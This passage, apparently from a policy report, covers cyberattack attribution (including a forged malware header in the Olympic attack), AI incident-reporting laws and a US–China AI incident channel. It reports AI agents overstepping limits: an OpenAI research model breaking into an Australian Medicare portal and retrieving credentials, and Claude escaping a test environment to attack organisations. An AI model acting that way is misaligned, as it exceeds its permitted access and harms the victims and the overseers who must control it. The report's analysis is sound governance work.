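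The malware destroyed files by overwriting them with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes, as a Lazarus program did. Kaspersky considered this a weak link to Lazarus, but then found a much stronger one in the Rich header. This is a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to the software they build, listing which tools the programmers used and how many components each contributed. The header in the Olympic malware was identical to the one in an older Lazarus program.

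Kaspersky's researchers checked the header against the rest of the file and found that somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the Olympic malware. According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from 1998. But the file referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and its start-up code could only have come from the 2010 version. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 version had a completely different header.

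The researchers also found a second copy of the malware, which someone in France had uploaded to a virus-scanning service that afternoon. Its timestamp was less than two hours after the attack on the hotels, and it shut computers down without the first copy's one-hour delay. Its header was genuine, and Kaspersky thought the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to add the fake one. The timestamp could be false, but the mismatch in the first copy doesn't depend on it.

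This showed that somebody had tried to frame Lazarus, but not who. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before. Anyone can rent both services, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence of forgery, and Kaspersky left open who was responsible. The clue is somewhat more credible because it points towards Russia and a Russian company published it.

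In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, over this attack and several others. They belonged to a different GRU unit from the one Western governments identify with Sofacy. If the charges are right, the rented services pointed to the correct agency but the wrong unit. No court has tested the evidence at trial, because the officers are out of reach in Russia.

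### Why governments withhold proof

In December 2016 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published a report on Russia's hacking of the Democratic Party. It included malware samples and described the hackers' methods, but it offered "little forensic evidence" for the government's earlier accusation, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, an article in the Texas Law Review.

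Governments have good reason to withhold evidence, because the best proof often reveals how they got it. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that their country's intelligence service had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and used a security camera to watch people entering the group's office. Such pictures would be among the hardest kinds of evidence for an outsider to forge, but the Dutch would have lost access to the camera by publishing them. Publishing how a forgery was detected also helps the next forger, who now knows to make a fake Rich header match the rest of the file.

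The think tank ORF America urges governments to give clear evidence when they accuse another state. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell an accusation based on strong secret evidence from a bluff, and the accused state can answer that there is no proof.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that future attribution rules should exclude claims based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. It would protect sources through sealed submissions, which international criminal courts already accept. These proposals conflict if the accused state cannot see the sealed evidence, because the state then cannot test it. But sharing the evidence would reveal the source to the government the accuser most wants to hide it from.

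### Accusations between the United States and China

On 26 August 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that it had seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter (*Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms*, 2026). It said both were the work of QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group employed by a private company in Nanjing. The victims it named include NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate.

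According to *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026), a tool called QScan searched the world for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them. Another tool, QTRouter, then sent hackers' traffic through these devices, so an attack could seem to come from another country or even from the victim's own area. The United States was therefore accusing China of using a service that fakes the network-address evidence of where an attack came from.

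The evidence was an FBI affidavit, a sworn statement that American officials released with the announcement. Greig reports that investigators traced addresses used in a 2019 attack on NASA to locations and email addresses in China. The affidavit named China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army as QTFY's main customers. The FBI also said that QTFY had customers outside the Chinese government, so finding its tools in an attack would not prove that the government ordered the attack.

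The FBI and the NSA also published a technical advisory. Uren (2026) adds in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that the American telecoms company Lumen had tracked the network for a year. Lumen described how QTFY sent traffic back to China through paid subscriptions to a commercial Chinese service. A court had approved the seizures, but American judges need only probable cause to approve them, which is well below the standard for a conviction, and they normally do so without hearing from the other side.

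China replied the next day (CNA, *China rejects US hacking claims*, 2026). *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) gives a fuller account, quoting the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian as saying that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong". Lin answered none of the technical claims but accused the NSA of breaking into China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and said that Washington had never responded to this charge.

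China had made that accusation in October 2025. Its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" and had exploited a flaw in a foreign brand of mobile phone, but did not name the brand (Fortune, 2025). China's national internet emergency centre also published a technical report, carried by the Chinese news site Huanqiu. According to the report, the NSA began spying on the phones of more than ten employees of the National Time Service Center in March 2022. From April 2023, it alleges, the intruders used stolen passwords to enter the time centre's computers, repeatedly in the early hours, Beijing time. It also alleges that from August 2023 to June 2024 they used a new set of attack tools against several internal systems and tried to reach an important timing system.

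These details describe an intrusion much better than they identify the intruder. Early morning in Beijing is afternoon in Washington, but it is also when any hacker would expect the office to be empty. The American evidence is somewhat stronger on identity because it includes email addresses and a named company, and because Lumen had studied the network separately.

Western commentators see such Chinese accusations as attempts to deflect criticism, according to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*. They may be right about the motive, but the charge could still be true, since breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job. The Record also carried a comment from an NSA official, so the American side had not been completely silent.

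The Chinese security company 360 has also supported China's accusations, telling the Global Times that it had helped trace attacks on the 2025 Asian Winter Games to an NSA unit. Each government's private backers therefore come from its own country, and neither government has let the other's experts examine the original data.

### Proposals for an international attribution body

In 2016 and 2017, Microsoft proposed an independent body in which technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would examine major cyberattacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. The company compared this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

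Microsoft also commissioned *Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. *Stateless Attribution* proposed a consortium with no states as members. Its members would be technical, policy and legal experts, as CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution* explains. The consortium would investigate with the victim's cooperation, using the victim's data and evidence from companies and researchers, and publish its findings for others to review. Leaving states out would prevent an accused government from blocking a finding, the way Russia could in the Security Council.

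The obvious objection is that states would not share intelligence with such a body, and that without it the body could not name the people who gave the orders. Supporters reply that private and academic evidence could be enough. Eichensehr finds in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that private attributions are often faster and more detailed than government ones, and that they cover cases on which governments choose to stay silent.

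The Olympic and QTFY cases support this reply up to a point. A private company exposed the forged header, and another mapped much of QTFY's network. But it was the FBI that said Chinese ministries were QTFY's customers, and American prosecutors who named the GRU officers. Evidence from private companies can usually identify machines and often a hacking group, but it can seldom show who gave the group its orders.

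Nobody has created either body. Eichensehr points out that a central institution would take a long time to set up, while private attribution already exists. Governments also had little reason to help, since an accuser would lose control over when to make a charge and the experts might contradict it. Companies risk losing customers in a country they accuse. The closest existing body is probably the CyberPeace Institute, which Microsoft and others helped to found in Geneva in 2019. It helps victims and documents attacks, but has not taken on the role of attributing them to states.

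### What states agreed at the UN

UN talks produced norms for making accusations but no body to investigate them. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed that states should consider "all relevant information" about an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution. It added that accusations against states should be substantiated, and that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame that country's government. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how all UN members accepted the 2015 norms in 2021. CSIS calls them politically binding but says that agreement on norms has not been enough by itself.

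Another expert group said in 2021 that the relevant information can include the results of consultations between the states concerned. A state that followed this advice would talk to the suspected government before accusing it in public. But the norms do not require anyone to publish evidence, and the United States and Britain say that international law does not either.

In 2024 the UN opened a global directory of contact points, where governments list diplomats and technical staff whom other governments can reach during an incident. The directory helps a state find the right official, but that official can still refuse to answer. A permanent UN forum on cybersecurity began work in 2026. It decides by consensus, so any accused member could block a finding against itself.

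### When an AI agent carries out the attack

An AI agent would weaken several of the usual clues to who is behind an attack. It can work at any hour, so the timing of its activity is weak evidence of where its operator lives. Two unconnected groups that use the same model may produce similar code, and either could ask the model to imitate a third group. The agent's mistakes may reflect the model more than the person who started it.

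Many attacks will probably mix human and machine work. In October 2026 the NSA and the FBI issued an advisory about hackers linked to the Chinese government who combine automated and hands-on methods (NSA, 2026).

Companies that run AI models may also be a new source of evidence. If attackers rent a commercial model, the company may have their account details, their instructions and a log of what the agent did. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic based this partly on its own records but did not publish technical data that outsiders could have used to check the attribution. An attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no such records with a company.

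*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) divides the attribution of such operations into three levels and applies them to three earlier cases. Stuxnet, widely thought to have been American and Israeli, damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. NotPetya spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Volt Typhoon is a Chinese group that hid inside American infrastructure for years.

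| Level | What must be shown | Stuxnet | NotPetya | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Several independent clues that a system under the state's control carried out the operation | Strong | Resolved | Weak |
| Operational | A record identifying the unit or commander that configured and activated the system | No public record | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Command | That the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts it would carry out, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use | Not met | Undocumented | Impossible to resolve |

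None of these cases shows whether investigators could attribute an attack to an AI agent. Stuxnet and NotPetya followed instructions people had programmed in advance. Malik and colleagues call Volt Typhoon's movement through networks "AI-driven", but Microsoft and American agencies described people typing commands and using the victims' own administrative tools.

Investigators can sometimes prove attribution at the technical level from outside, but they must both identify the system and show that the state controlled it. If the system was a rented or downloaded model, they could identify it and still not know whether the state controlled it.

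The operational level depends on a record in the accused state's files. None has surfaced for Stuxnet, some 16 years after its discovery. Intercepts or a defector might substitute for one, but the definition requires a record.

Attributing an incident to a commander is harder still. Malik and colleagues note that an agent working at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that knowing of some risk, however low, did not make a commander liable. The International Criminal Court's rule is broader and also covers commanders who should have known. In some incidents, nobody may have given an order, as with the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026.

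Finding a state responsible does not always require all three levels. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, and Malik and colleagues explain that this holds even if a machine carried out the individual action. If investigators could prove that a military cyber unit was running the agent, they would not need to find the written order or establish the commander's state of mind.

Investigators would need much more evidence if a contractor like the Nanjing company had run the attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything done by the Nicaraguan rebels it supported, even though it had financed and equipped them and helped choose their targets. Under that test, proof that a ministry had bought a contractor's hacking services would probably not be enough. Investigators would have to show that the ministry had directed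 or controlled the particular attack.

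## Rules for reporting AI incidents, 2024 to 2026

An AI company's logs may be the best evidence of what an AI agent did and who started it. Since 2024, several governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents, usually within days. The reports go to a regulator in the company's own country or in a market where it sells, so the harmed country's government may never see them.

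### Who must report, and how fast

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. This leaves Article 73 with little to apply to until December 2027. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. It requires reports "without undue delay", and a code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines for these reports.

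China has no single law on AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content, which is a much narrower category than harm. China's shortest reporting deadlines are in its general cybersecurity rules, which would cover an AI agent's attack on a Chinese network.

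| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The authority in the EU country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
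| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| China, generative AI rules | Providers of public services | The responsible regulators | No fixed number of hours | August 2023 |
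| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | The internet regulator, or the police and sector regulator for critical infrastructure | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | November 2025 |

In February 2025 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework, a standard form with 29 fields. Using the form is voluntary, but anyone who does must complete seven of the fields. If governments used it, investigators could search for earlier incidents with the same cause.

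The deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident. A company that takes months to look through its logs may therefore miss no deadline, even if the victim has been exposed the whole time.

None of these rules gives a foreign state the right to see evidence or join an inquiry. The EU comes closest, because Article 78 of the AI Act allows but does not require the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. California may pass reports to the US federal government and to state bodies, but the reports are exempt from its public records law, so a foreign government would probably have to ask Washington for them. Under China's rules, reports go to Chinese authorities, with no provision for sharing them abroad.

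A government with a large market can also get evidence by regulating the foreign companies that sell there. The AI Act binds American companies that sell in Europe, and the Commission can demand documents from them, require access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Australia had no comparable AI law in 2026, when an American company's agent got into an Australian government website.

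### The Medicare breach

OpenAI asked an experimental, internal-only model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model tried and failed to access non-public data at a national health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

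By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of old agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach only nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

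Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. Services Australia had its own network records but no reason to look at them.

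Even after the disclosure, people disagreed about what the agent had done. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had found a way around repeated refusals. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes a review of archived copies of the website, whose code directed visitors to a part of the server that required no login. On this reading, the agent may have simply followed the directions in the site's code.

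OpenAI's account also changed. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. On 28 September it apologised in a post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises that post as saying that the model ran commands on the server and retrieved internal files and credentials. If that is right, the agent did considerably more than follow the site's directions. OpenAI may have found more as it kept looking, but only the agent's logs could show this, and Martin reports that neither side had released them by 25 September.

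OpenAI also decided which incidents were worth reporting. It did not tell the health institute about the agents' activity there until 24 September, saying the activity had not met its disclosure thresholds. Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents, points out that OpenAI did not explain in its post what the thresholds are.

### Who investigated the breach

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review with Australia's cybersecurity agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia itself. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review had to assess whether Australia's laws and procedures were fit for such incidents. It did not have to make an independent finding on what the agent had done, so it could criticise OpenAI's delay without settling the dispute about the hack.

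Services Australia could examine its own server but needed OpenAI for the rest of the evidence. The company had offered a briefing and "supporting evidence" in its first email, and the agency first asked it for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls OpenAI's engagement since the disclosure constructive, but finds the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government, whose procedures were designed for malicious attacks and did not reveal the wider significance of this incident.

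On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), they include an option to punish companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Despite the headline, the review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

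Foreign rules would have done little for Australia. If the EU code covered an unreleased model and the breach counted as serious under it, OpenAI should have reported the breach by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But that report would have gone to Brussels. SB 53 probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt, and New York's law was not yet in force.

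### The European inquiries

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

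On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says the investigations could open in December or slip to January, and the Commission could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

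Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the main legal difficulty, which is whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that both incidents are exempt because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

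The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they never meant to test anything on outsiders' computers. That argument is fairly good for a model that broke out of a closed environment, but weaker for one like the Medicare agent, which OpenAI had sent onto the internet to do research. The Commission could also avoid the problem by asking whether the companies handle the risks of the models they already sell in Europe. Its questions about security and monitoring would suit that approach.

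The Commission reportedly also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. If they had, it would be investigating on behalf of the injured side. It could fine the company, and no American officials would take part. The Commission might get better evidence than a commission of inquiry could, but the US government would have little reason to treat its findings as neutral.

### When an incident should go to other governments

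*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Working through them in order leads to one of three results: "escalate" (governments should coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) or "discard" (no international response is needed). The last column below is a rough attempt to apply the criteria to the Medicare breach, which the paper does not discuss.

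| Criterion | Test | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? | Arguable; the agent exceeded its instructions |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together? | Probably |
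| 5. Harm | Is the harm of a recognised type, and is it severe or catastrophic? | Minor by itself |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing it take international coordination? | Probably not for this one breach |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | None known |
| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries? | Yes |

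An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to "escalate", as does one that is severe and crosses borders. The Medicare breach would probably have got an "alert". The fourth criterion could change that, because OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and together these might look much more serious than the breach of one statistics portal.

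Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented incidents. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered an escalation, at which step and on what evidence, and then varied the facts to see when the result changed. They classed five incidents as "escalate", including a state-sponsored cyberattack, a wave of sexual deepfakes and a Russian influence campaign. They classed two as "alert", including one in which an autonomous agent pursued its own aims. Applying the criteria, they discarded the other three, which were an alleged ricin plot, a failure to pass on a public safety warning, and a case of military targeting.

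The discarded military case shows that the criteria have a serious gap for disputes between rival states. They incorporate existing exclusions, and the EU AI Act excludes military systems. The second step would therefore have excluded the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, although it came closer to starting a war than anything on the list of ten.

The test is useful for finding weak points, but it is not strong evidence that the criteria work. The people who designed the criteria also scored the incidents, and two of the results are hard to follow. The deepfake case and a case of psychological harm to chatbot users both came out as "escalate" because of their combined severity, although neither was rated "severe" in any single category of harm.

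The paper's criticism of existing laws is more convincing. Most reporting triggers in the AI Act and SB 53 apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights must be reported only if it leads to harm, and the developer may never find out whether it did. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

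The laws also assess incidents one at a time, so they miss harm that accumulates. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour, and each image looked much less serious than all of them together. EU rules for banks' computer failures, by contrast, require firms to assess incidents with the same cause together.

Some thresholds, such as the AI Act's "infringement" of laws that protect fundamental rights, are too vague for a company to apply. SB 53's figures are precise but very high. Its definition of a catastrophe starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which leaves out many incidents that another government would want to know about.

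Finally, the laws are designed for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms continue at a low level all the time. OpenAI, for example, estimated that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on a normal range and raising the alarm when the rate falls outside it, as banks do with fraud losses.

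### Penalties and honest reporting

Australia's review asked for both meaningful penalties and open cooperation with AI companies. Wei and Heim's comparison of nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, suggests that one reporting system can seldom deliver both, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer what went wrong. Systems that aim at both learning and punishment are rare, and Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each.

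American aviation shows how the separation can work. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintended violations that pilots report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. One recommendation in Australia's review similarly suggests legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses early.

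Confidential reporting is much less useful in a dispute between states, because the injured government needs to know which company and which system were involved. A commission of inquiry could probably use anonymous reports only to learn whether a fault had appeared elsewhere.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. Air traffic staff file only 7 per cent of the reports in the American database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, but they add details to another 7 per cent filed by others. In an AI incident, the developer, the victim and the company hosting the model might each know part of what happened, and their separate reports would be harder to falsify than a single one.

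The response to a report matters as much as the report itself. Wei and Heim distinguish between sharing the information with others, disclosing it to the public, auditing the company and taking regulatory action. Most of the AI laws are clearer about the first report than about any of these steps. The EU code is stricter than most, since it also calls for updates while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its end.

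### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

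These evaluators could be valuable witnesses to an AI incident. They may already know the company's systems, and if they have access to the right logs, they could copy or seal those logs in the first hours, before anyone has a motive to edit them. Government inspectors would probably arrive much later. The arrangements are too recent for the evaluators to have seen the Medicare breach as it happened.

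Unlike bank examiners, who work for the state and have legal powers, the evaluators are there because the company agreed to let them in. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Such powers are reasonable for trade secrets, but after an incident the confidential details may include the instructions the agent received or the safeguards that failed. Weapons inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention must record how much access they got, and evaluators could similarly mark every cut and give the reason for it.

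Beijing would hardly regard the evaluators as neutral in a dispute with Washington, because they are American or British organisations. The evaluators might also need the company's permission to show a foreign commission anything they had not published.

Transluce may be the most credible witness of the four, because it has also collected evidence from outside OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that Transluce linked OpenAI to groups of agents that probed the Australian health institute and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Transluce did not need OpenAI's permission to gather that evidence, and a foreign investigator could compare it with the company's logs.

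## The US–China AI incident channel and proposals for joint review

National reporting laws do not require anyone to tell a rival government about an AI incident. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other directly about AI incidents.

### How the channel came about

The idea followed President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected discussions on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups to begin within four to eight weeks. This account comes from *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh's preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The talks took about four months to start.

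On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to the Associated Press story *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026), Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

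Four days later China's commerce ministry called these talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials from both sides had met once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but nothing lasting came of it. The trade negotiators have more influence with their leaders, but a channel they run could suffer whenever the tariff talks do.

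Trump and Xi endorsed a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents at their Washington summit, and both governments published statements on 26 September. The White House announced the channel (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due "by November" (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, CBS News, 2026).

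The state broadcaster CCTV published the Chinese statement as a list of eight points. The statement uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. It promises a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

The difference in terms is probably a matter of branding, since the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. It could still cause trouble if an official argued that a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo had nothing to do with superintelligence. The more important problem is that neither side publicly defined an incident or promised to report one.

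There seem to have been few details even in private. A week after the summit, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks.

### What the two governments had settled by early December

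Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to Sputnik, he said the two governments were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, and that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings. The talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

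EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. People close to the Chinese negotiators had earlier told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, that the two sides had left specific questions for November because they had very little time in September. Yuyuan Tantian's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists what they still had to decide, including which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what to do about a government that fails to report.

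Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's published account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention a military agreement or the incident channel.

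A rule about human involvement would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, where people were already involved at every step.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, a commentary in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described it as due that month, and neither government seems to have announced it since. The officials may have postponed the talks or held them quietly. No thresholds, staffing or follow-up procedure had become public by 5 December. The leaders were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

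### A duty to warn and a right to investigate

The September agreement gives the two governments a channel for sending each other warnings. As far as the public record shows, it does not require either government to send a warning or give the recipient a right to investigate whether the warning is true.

States have agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents without agreeing to inspections. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after Chernobyl, requires members to tell other countries at once about a radioactive release that might harm them across a border. A member must give the time, place and known or suspected cause, and answer further questions as far as it reasonably can, but it does not have to let anyone into the reactor.

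That arrangement works partly because other countries can detect a radiation release that a government tries to hide. Swedish monitoring stations picked up the fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident. An AI incident may leave no such obvious evidence abroad, as the Medicare breach showed.

A government also can't warn others about something its companies haven't told it. Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped and could cause confusion, but they would start anyway because mature systems could take too long to develop. That seems right for a channel, which needs few resources. But in the early years, silence from Washington or Beijing would be very weak evidence that no incident had occurred.

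The two countries' commentators also disagree about how binding the arrangement should be. Elmgren and Koh want it to be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, while Yuyuan Tantian wants constraints on a government that fails to report. To apply those constraints to the United States, China would have to show that American officials had known of an incident and not reported it, which it could hardly do without seeing American records. An enforceable duty to warn therefore needs some right to investigate.

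### The proposal for a standing dialogue

Elmgren and Koh's channel would carry technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, stolen models and misuse by non-state groups. They deliberately exclude investigation, along with attribution, intelligence exchange and "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents". They define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response.

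The State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers, might run the American side of the channel. China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could run the Chinese side. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to stop when relations worsen.

This makes the channel easier to agree on, but it excludes many incidents that states would dispute. If an AI agent shut down a Chinese port, Washington might report a malfunction while Beijing suspected an attack. In the first hours, nobody could tell whether the channel covered the event, and an accusation of attack might take the event out of the channel when the two governments most needed to talk.

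The later IAPS proposal goes further. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent dialogue with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting procedures for notifying each other of an incident
- consulting after an incident and reviewing it

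Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, which would oversee several subgroups. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover military and non-military matters. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

The fourth function comes closest to a joint investigation. If officials followed the proposal's main model, a military agreement on safety at sea, each government would bring its own account and decide which records to show. Engineers who already knew one another and used the same definitions could still narrow a disagreement to a few technical questions. But the review could not force either government to share a log.

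### The maritime agreement of 1998

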